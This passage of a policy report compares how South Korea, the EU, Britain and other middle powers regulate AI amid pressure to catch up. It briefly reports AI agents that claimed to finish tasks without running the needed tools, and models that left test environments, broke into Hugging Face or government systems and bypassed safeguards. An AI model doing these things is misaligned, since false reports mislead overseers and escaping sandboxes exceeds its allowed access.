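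Support for stricter rules therefore came from both main parties, in the same summer that ministers promised to catch up. But the changes that became law in 2026 mostly promoted AI. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, though the same amendments provide help for people who struggle to use AI (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). In August parliament allowed developers to use lawfully collected personal data under certain conditions (이, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과*). An October amendment requires anyone who builds training data with state money to share that data (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*). By contrast, all nine of the summer's bills were still in committee or open for comment in early August.

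The strategy committee's November framework similarly directs ministries to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones. But it allows quick legislation where misuse of AI endangers life or basic rights and existing law is inadequate.

### Do state-funded models have to pass a safety test?

The teams face safety tests, but a poor result does not appear to disqualify them. In the contest's second round, safety was one of seven fields, along with others such as mathematics and knowledge, in a Korean benchmark worth 15 points. If the fields counted equally, safety was worth about two points in a hundred. The teams averaged 13.05 on this benchmark and the winner scored 13.4, so it hardly separated them. Two points could decide a close contest, but a team could also offset a low safety score with a high mathematics score. The only minimum standard in the ministry's account of the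 round was originality, which required a team to have built its model independently.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, tested the contest's models separately. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview that the institute provides evidence but does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He called pre-release access an unsolved problem, because companies do not grant it just because the institute wants to test their models. He has asked the government for a sealed facility where companies could test AI without risk to outside networks.

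The institute has also published little. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but released only their names and the kinds of test. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that people in the industry suspected the institute did not want to expose how far the contest's models trailed foreign ones. If they are right, national competition kept some safety information from the public. But this is speculation by outsiders, and companies everywhere prefer to keep poor results private.

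The institute has since become more open. In June it published detailed results of joint tests with Singapore, in which AI agents mishandled sensitive data while following ordinary instructions, and some claimed to have finished tasks without running the tools they needed. The report did not name the models. Kim has promised to publish as much as possible unless the company involved objects, so companies can still block publication.

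### Urgency or a new law's problems?

Urgency clearly affected the strategy committee's decision not to slow AI development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies called for a more controlled pace of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside safety checks each time AI reached a certain level of capability. On 1 October the committee held a seminar on the idea and rejected a slowdown for Korea. According to *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (박, 2026), the committee reasoned that Korea had to chase the United States and China while competing with other countries for third place.

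Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the contest team Upstage, told the seminar that slowing down in Korea alone would lock in the gap. He wanted Korea to acquire self-improving AI first and consider restraint afterwards (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*). He has an obvious commercial interest, but part of his argument is sound. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a latecomer adds no danger until it reaches the frontier, so a Korean pause in 2026 would do little for safety. His timetable is more worrying because it postpones restraint until Korean systems could add danger. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said frontier AI had to be safe, and the committee proposed strengthening checks and controls at the same time.

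The evidence that urgency softened enforcement of the Act is much weaker. The law's light design predates Lee's government, and the grace period began ten months before Eom's speech. Lee's warning about a day's delay came two months before the grace period, so it may have contributed. But the unclear rules are a simpler explanation. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes and complained that the Act treated AI used only inside a company like AI sold to customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). Yet according to the lawyer's guide, using AI for internal work does not by itself bring a company under these duties. If the largest companies and a specialist lawyer read the scope differently, fines in the first year would have fallen on companies that misunderstood the rules as much as on careless ones.

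Critics who want stronger protection have similar complaints. At a meeting in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had which duties, and that victims had no procedure for claiming compensation when an AI agent caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Industry lobbying presumably also contributed to the softer start, though companies that ask for clearer rules do not always want weaker ones.

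Foreign pressure is the hardest explanation to support. Amazon praised the policy nine months after the grace period began, which doesn't show that foreign pressure brought it about. Korea depends on American chips and models, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel over regulation. But some governments abroad were adding rules. Australia was preparing mandatory risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI in November, and New York had begun registering companies under its own safety law (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*).

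Unclear rules therefore probably explain most of the grace period, but this explanation will weaken as the ministry clarifies the rules. The Act's first year ends on 22 January 2027, two months before the frontier project is due to start. If officials extend the grace period after settling what counts as high-impact, or exempt the new project's model from the duties for powerful systems, the "golden time" will be a much more likely explanation.

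## The European Union and Britain: competitiveness and the timing of AI rules

South Korea was lenient with companies during the first year its AI law was in force. The European Union went further in July 2026, changing the dates in its AI Act six days before some of the most demanding duties were due to apply. Britain still had no such law in December 2026, although its government had promised one in 2024.

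### How Europe came to postpone its rules

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report requested by the European Commission. He noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European. He called Europe's weak growth an "existential challenge". He argued that Europe had largely missed the gains from the internet, but that with AI "a window has opened" to catch up. He did not say when it would close. Most of his remedies involved money, including €750–800 billion of extra investment a year, but he also complained that the AI Act overlapped with data protection law.

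The Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, introduced it by saying "Time to act is now." The plan proposed tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and building up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Chatham House notes that the plan also promoted democratic values and trustworthy AI. It offered companies a help desk for the AI Act and did not propose delaying the Act.

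Pressure for a delay grew in the summer of 2025. In July the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral AI and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In August the European standards bodies missed their second deadline for the technical standards that companies needed. In September Draghi called for a pause on the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until officials better understood the drawbacks. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November in a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

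### What moved and what stayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the part of that package that amends the AI Act. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the national governments on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July.

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a company uses it for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring or lending, or if it is a safety part of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The amendment postponed these duties for both kinds of system.

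| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
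| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the new date would have depended on whether the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest possible start. Parliament and the governments fixed the dates instead. Companies now know when the duties begin, but the duties cannot begin earlier if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the rules without them or change the law a second time.

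The delay also has a lasting effect. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin stays exempt unless its maker changes the design significantly. The exemption also covers all copies of the same model sold later. A company could start selling a hiring system in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption soon, but companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

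Some duties became permanently lighter. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take steps to support their learning. Machinery moved out of the Act's main rules for high-risk products, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Medium-sized companies gained some of the concessions that the Act had reserved for small ones, including lower maximum fines.

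The amendment strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, seal them during an inspection, copy records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

### The rules for the most powerful models

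The EU kept to its timetable for regulating general-purpose models, which are at the centre of the race. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), Xinhua's summary of the Commission's announcement.

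For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. The Commission still describes technical talks with developers as its first tool of choice, and most developers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice.

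The AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but without enforcement the duty achieved little in its first year. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

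The Office may also lack staff. A study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, cited in Lawfare, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus gave the Office more to supervise and required the Commission to provide adequate resources, but set no figure. Understaffing could weaken the rules for frontier models less visibly than postponing them would, because it doesn't require a vote.

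### Were missing standards the real reason?

The recitals (numbered reasons that open an EU law) of the amending regulation cite delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, along with the resulting compliance costs. They cite competitiveness as a reason to order further standards for makers of regulated products. The reasons given do not include a shortage of time for Europe to catch up with the United States or China. The only urgent date in the text is the EU's own deadline of 2 August.

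The first two reasons are well documented. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that deadline and its extension. They published their first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others are still in development. National governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

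Missing standards did not force the EU to postpone any of its AI rules. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it kept the duties for those models on schedule by relying on the code of practice. It could have published its own specifications for high-risk systems, although according to the recitals these were late as well. But the two cases differ, since a handful of large developers can negotiate a code with one office in Brussels, while the high-risk rules affect companies of every size under 27 national authorities.

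Late standards also cannot explain why the EU lightened the duty to train staff, because that duty had applied since February 2025 and needed no technical standard. The recitals justify the change by citing the duty's cost to companies, especially small ones. The concessions to medium-sized companies are also meant to cut costs. So late standards explain most of the delay, while most of the permanent changes come from the wish to cut costs. Warnings about falling behind probably made both easier to pass, since Draghi had already told governments that regulation was part of the problem.

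Lobbying could explain part of the outcome. The companies that wrote in July 2025 to ask for a pause wanted it to cover general-purpose models too, but it did not. Banks, which use AI to decide on loans, welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

American pressure is a weaker explanation for the timing of the EU's AI rules. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* describes Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a sign that US policy was moving from AI safety to AI opportunity. Vance also warned Europeans against excessive regulation. But the EU kept the rules that most affect American companies, which develop most of the leading general-purpose models.

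A change of politicians also mattered, because those who delayed the rules were largely not the ones who had fought for them. In June 2024, soon after the old Parliament passed the Act, Europeans elected a new one that leaned further to the right. The Commission that took office that December made competitiveness its main theme.

Postponing the high-risk rules was an odd way for the EU to catch up, if that was the purpose. The Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, so American and Chinese suppliers got the same extra time as European ones. The delay makes AI cheaper to adopt in European banks and hospitals, but there is less sign that the window is closing for adoption than for any other aim.

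### What the delay costs

Some critics of the Act think the delay changed very little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that Brussels only gained time. On this reading, enforcing the rules in August 2026 would mostly have produced paperwork, because companies had no agreed way to show that they complied.

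The EU's data protection authorities accepted the case for simpler rules in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, but worried about postponing core protections. They asked legislators to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had gone further in November 2025, calling the whole Digital Omnibus, which also proposed loosening data protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

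Nobody can measure the harm from the delay directly, since the high-risk rules have never applied in the EU. It is probably smaller for products than for the uses on the Act's list. A medical device containing AI already has to meet the EU's safety rules for medical devices. Someone rejected by a hiring system can rely on laws against discrimination but has to prove what happened, and the postponed duties on logs and documentation would have helped. Such people will have a weaker case during the 16-month delay, and for longer where a system keeps its exemption.

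According to the recitals, the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That claim is hard to accept for people affected by systems that the delay exempts. The EU traded some safety for lower costs by delaying enforcement, but this tradeoff has little to do with the danger in the race models, because the EU kept its precautions for the most powerful AI.

### Britain's plan for growth

British warnings about a closing window predate the present government. In February 2024, under the Conservatives, a House of Lords committee wrote of "a short window to steer the UK towards a positive outcome" (*Large language models and generative AI*, 2024). According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It warned that Britain would fall behind competitors and come to depend on foreign companies unless the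 government gave more weight to opportunities. The committee also wanted more action on near-term risks, so it was not asking for less protection overall.

Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, it promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Six months later the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China, and wanted the country to make AI as well as buy it. His 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI by 2030 and a new state unit to back British AI companies.

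Clifford's plan recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the plan a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and presented it as building on the government's steps towards safety (Kyle, 2025). He enclosed the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI's risks by scientists from many countries.

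Britain was also not really trying to build everything itself. The plan divides computing power into what the state owns or allocates, what private companies run in Britain, and what foreign partners supply. Chatham House considers fully home-grown AI economically and practically unrealistic for the country.

### A new name for the institute

The Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* calls it the first state-backed body dedicated to AI safety research. The institute grew out of the same effort as that year's Bletchley Park summit, which focused on advanced models and extreme risks, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

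On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, objected to dropping bias from the institute's work, since discrimination by AI systems also harms people.

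The renaming narrowed the institute's subject, but the institute kept testing frontier models, the work that bears most directly on the AI race. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing more than 30 models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

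### The missing law

The institute can test a new model only if the developer agrees. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to stop a release.

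| Measure | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Law on the most powerful models | Promised in July 2024, not passed |
| Institute's work on bias and free speech | Dropped in February 2025 |
| Testing of frontier models | Continued, with voluntary access |
| Team on criminal misuse | Added in February 2025 |
| Power to inspect and test AI companies | Proposed in October 2026 |

The last measure comes closest to the promised law. In October 2026 the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the discretion this would give ministers as very broad. The clause would fill one of the gaps the committee identified, but a power to inspect does not set requirements for developers.

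Ministers announced other measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They include changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the minister called frontier AI "a question of national security". But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

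### Why the law stalled

The timing suggests American influence. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and it renamed the institute three days later. *The Guardian* reported that month that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Officials gave other reasons for rejecting the declaration, including that it did not address harder questions of national security.

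A second explanation is that the bill grew. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, after a long fight in Parliament over whether AI companies could train on creative work without permission. Progress on a narrow safety bill then depended on settling a much harder dispute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for keeping frontier safety in a separate, flexible bill that leaves technical details to expert authorities. Such a bill would also answer the objection that AI changes too fast for legislation.

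The wish to catch up probably mattered too, but differently from how the race models describe. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a law on frontier models would have slowed few British rivals, but it might have annoyed the American companies whose data centres and offices ministers wanted to attract. That gives a government a reason to go slowly on regulation even if it does not believe there is a deadline for catching up.

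The change of government in 2024 does not explain the delay, since Labour came to power promising the law. Labour's change of leader from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham may have helped revive the subject, but events were also drawing attention to it. The Commons committee cites AI agents that broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. Parliament's human rights committee had already asked in September 2026 for a new law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

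Urgency about competition did not stop ministers from proposing the inspection powers in October 2026, the same month the government's science advisers warned that Britain could end up as merely a customer for AI. American policy had also changed since the Paris summit. After the United States cut off foreign access to two models on security grounds, Britain had less reason to fear that its own security rules would look hostile.

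It is unclear how much safety Britain lost by waiting. Developers have let the institute test many of their models without a law requiring it, and a hurried statute in 2025 might have set the wrong thresholds. The committee argues that voluntary access offers no protection when a company has the most reason to refuse it, such as after an accident or just before a profitable release. A legal duty would help in those cases, although the EU's experience with Hugging Face suggests that it also needs enforcement.

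The Commons committee also writes of a "window of opportunity", but in a report that calls for stronger rules. The phrase heads its chapter on Britain's international leadership, and the committee hopes that the country can sell AI testing and assurance to the world. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees a similar chance in Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In 2024, the House of Lords committee had used the idea of a short window to argue for a shift towards AI's opportunities, alongside action on near-term risks.

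## Do middle powers race one another?

The models of racing require at least two competitors who want the same prize. American and Chinese companies are so far ahead that the models predict most middle powers are more likely to be discouraged than to rush. But middle powers are closer rivals to one another. In October 2026, South Korea's AI strategy committee rejected a slowdown partly because of the competition for third place.

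### Who wants to be third

South Korea's government has promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan now has the same aim. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (Jiji Press, November 2026) reported that the Japanese government would write this aim into its three main national security documents, which it planned to revise by the end of the year. The governing party broadly approved an outline that calls for Japan to rely less on foreign AI, invest heavily in automated driving and physical AI, and gain a technological advantage that makes it indispensable to other countries.

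Other countries' claims are vaguer or concern something else. British ministers have called their country the world's third-largest AI market, but market size is little evidence of how capable its models are. The United Arab Emirates has a national strategy for becoming a world leader in AI by 2031. *India emerges as key player in global AI ecosystem* (2026) describes India as a "third force", but the phrase comes from an analysis by the news agency Pressenza, not from the Indian government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada's strategy of June 2026 concentrates on protecting Canadians from harm, spreading the use of AI, building Canadian-controlled infrastructure and helping domestic companies grow.

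Which country ranks third in AI depends on the measure. South Korea came third in a count of notable models, while Britain bases its claim to third place on the size of its market. Governments can choose the measure that suits them, so several can announce success in the same year. A country that comes fourth can still buy or download the same foreign models as the country that comes third.

The race for third place could still be close, and close races are the dangerous ones in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If Japan and South Korea were 0.1 apart in capability and each considered the other's success as bad as a disaster, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each considered the other's success only a tenth as bad as a disaster, the leader would take every precaution.

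Middle powers probably feel little real enmity over a ranking. The model also assumes that the winner gets a uniquely powerful AI, but third place mostly brings prestige, investment and some bargaining power. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a race for third place adds no catastrophic danger until one of the competitors reaches the frontier. It could still cause more ordinary harm, for example if a government tolerated badly tested medical or hiring systems to help a national company.

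### Bidding for data centres, chips and people

The clearest rivalry over sites is inside the European Union. Brookings describes member states competing over where to put computing power, whose company should lead, who should pay and who should get the jobs. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, two more than it had planned in 2025, so most of the 27 members cannot host one.

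This competition has not led to a larger common subsidy. The tender offers up to €10 billion in EU and national money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings calculates that the public commitment has fallen over 18 months. National governments may still be outbidding one another with land, electricity or tax relief, which the EU total does not include.

Other middle powers attract data centres with advantages they did not have to create. Chatham House points to cheap energy in the Gulf states and to the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland, where data centres need less power for cooling. It suggests energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI.

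They mostly use these advantages to attract foreign companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government had committed C$2 billion to computing power for the whole country. When one company's investment is several times larger than a national programme, governments have a strong reason to compete for it. But the size of an investment does not show whether the host offered lower taxes or weaker rules to get it.

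Some of the supposed rivals also finance each other. MGX, an investment fund owned by Abu Dhabi, is working with France and the chipmaker Nvidia to build Europe's largest AI campus there. Both countries want to be centres for AI, but in this project the Emirates gain a stake and France gains the computing power.

Japan and South Korea compete more directly, because they have chosen some of the same technologies. Japan's counterpart to South Korea's frontier project is Noetra, a company that a state agency selected to develop models for robots and other machines. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra and it plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 chips of the same generation, and physical AI is also one of its "megaprojects". Both countries therefore need the same American supplier and hope to sell to some of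 the same customers.

Noetra does not have a two-year deadline, however. It aims to finish a model that handles several kinds of data around the 2028 fiscal year and one designed for robots around 2030. This timetable suggests that Japanese officials don't expect the chance to catch up to disappear by 2028.

Countries compete less when they choose different specialities. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, for example, invests in companies like a venture capital fund and has backed Isomorphic Labs, which develops AI for drug design (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026). Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. If it succeeded, other countries would lose market share, but this ordinary industrial competition gives governments little reason to weaken AI safety rules.

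Middle powers compete for researchers mainly with the United States. Chatham House notes that Britain has invested in headhunting and scholarships and explored changes to its immigration policy. But Google bought the London company DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, and a steady stream of British AI specialists later moved to the United States. A more generous visa in Canada or France could draw some of these specialists, but American salaries are a bigger obstacle for all three countries.

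### Light rules in Japan and India

Governments could also compete by regulating less. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, the government sets a national strategy and companies are expected to cooperate with it, but the law includes no fines. India relies mainly on guidelines published that year. Both governments want AI investment, which may be one reason they regulate lightly.

Japan's rules are less permissive in practice than on paper. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them legally binding. But a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of security screening of telecoms suppliers, which the government introduced as guidance without naming the supplier everyone understood it to be about. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI also requires suppliers to test a system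 before release and again after a major update, but it applies only to companies that sell to the state.

India's guidelines recommend human approval before an AI system takes a critical action on its own. They also propose a national database of AI incidents with no penalties attached, so that companies will be more willing to report. Schwab and colleagues say India is the only jurisdiction in their sample to leave out penalties deliberately. India does have binding rules for online platforms, which can lose their legal protection if they fail to act on certain unlawful material.

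Lighter rules may not attract many developers. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. A developer can prepare full risk assessments for Europe and disclose much less elsewhere, at little extra cost. If so, a country with light rules saves the developer some paperwork but gives it no strong reason to move. The argument is weaker when a rule requires changes to the model itself, as some of the EU's requirements for the most advanced models may eventually do.

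Canada provides better evidence that economic aims can influence regulation. Its government introduced a comprehensive AI bill in 2022, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations says critics had found the bill vague and complained about the lack of public consultation. The government has since chosen narrower laws against specific harms. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government prefers to regulate by sector because its priority is commercialisation. This is one person's explanation, and it concerns a wish to sell Canadian AI rather than fear of a deadline. By October 2026, Canadian officials were considering a regulator for AI (McLauchlan 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

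### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues offer the widest comparison of middle powers' rules. They studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to look for risks to a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification:** testing a model, or checking what its developer says about it.
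- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** bans on particular uses or abilities, and ways of detecting breaches.
- **Serious incident reporting:** duties to tell someone after serious harm has occurred.

If a completed search found nothing in an area, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries with no rule from those nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The final data contain 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

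Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, although the paper's conclusion gives fifteen. Both figures include bills and strategies, so they overstate how advanced regulation is. Chile, for instance, is counted in three areas because of a bill that has been before its legislature since 2024.

Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Evaluation is particularly weak. Only six of the 136 provisions on it are in binding law, and 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

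The paper's summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. However, its detailed results count an article of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation rule that applies to developers, so South Korea is at least a partial exception.

The paper gives both totals for four of the countries with ambitions in AI:

| Country | Provisions in the four areas | Binding provisions |
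|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |

Countries that want to be third in AI evidently do not all regulate it in the same way. Japan and South Korea state nearly the same ambition, but half of South Korea's provisions are binding and none of Japan's are. Britain has more binding provisions than either, but all twelve are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

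The study cannot show that urgency caused weak rules, because it does not measure urgency. Schwab and colleagues recorded what the rules required at one moment, but not how the rules had changed or what ministers believed when they wrote them. Most of the rules come from older institutions, such as financial regulators and data protection authorities, which could regulate only companies they already supervised. This limit would leave gaps in the rules for developers even if nobody had talked about a closing window.

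One pattern in the study fits the idea that governments protect their industries. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding rules, while countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary ones. Schwab and colleagues treat this pattern as a question for further research. The three countries' comprehensive bills had not passed, and strict duties are easier to propose than to enact. Schwab and colleagues also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

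A proper test would compare each government's rules before and after it began warning of a deadline, and would include similar governments that gave no such warning. South Korea would be a difficult case for the theory, because its parliament passed the AI Basic Act before President Lee took office and began his campaign to catch up.

### Canada looks for partners

Some middle powers have responded to the leaders by cooperating. In January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies with the largest data centres. He proposed "variable geometry", in which countries form different coalitions for different problems.

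Canada put this into practice on 30 October, when it joined the EU's shared supercomputing network. According to McLauchlan, the network includes 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories". Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said this gave them computing power that "no one can build alone". Canada is also building its own public supercomputer for C$890 million, and Solomon was open to adding it to the network.

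The two sides also agreed to take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States. This dependence is a long-standing weakness, and the cable would be as useful in 2035 as in 2028.

At the same summit, Canada announced that it would take a stake in Cohere, the Toronto company whose models make Canada a borderline case among AI middle powers. Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha, Germany's leading AI company, in what amounts to a takeover. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) treats the alliance between the two countries as a central part of Canada's strategy. The merged company will be larger, but Germany will no longer have a separate national champion.

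Canada is still pursuing its own national projects. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, links the government's promise of 500 megawatts of computing capacity to smaller companies that larger ones are crowding out. A country can therefore share a supercomputer with Europe while trying to give its own start-ups an advantage over European ones.

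Britain is looking for partners too, mainly on security. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends making "coalitions of the willing" an overarching aim, including during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (July 2026) argues that a middle power gets leverage from both national strengths and alliances.

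On 9 November, about two weeks before the news that Japan would aim for third place, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a meeting hosted by France that the use of AI in cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI made international cooperation essential (*Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026)). She also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. Japan can compete with South Korea to sell robots while sharing an interest in preventing an attack that would harm both countries.

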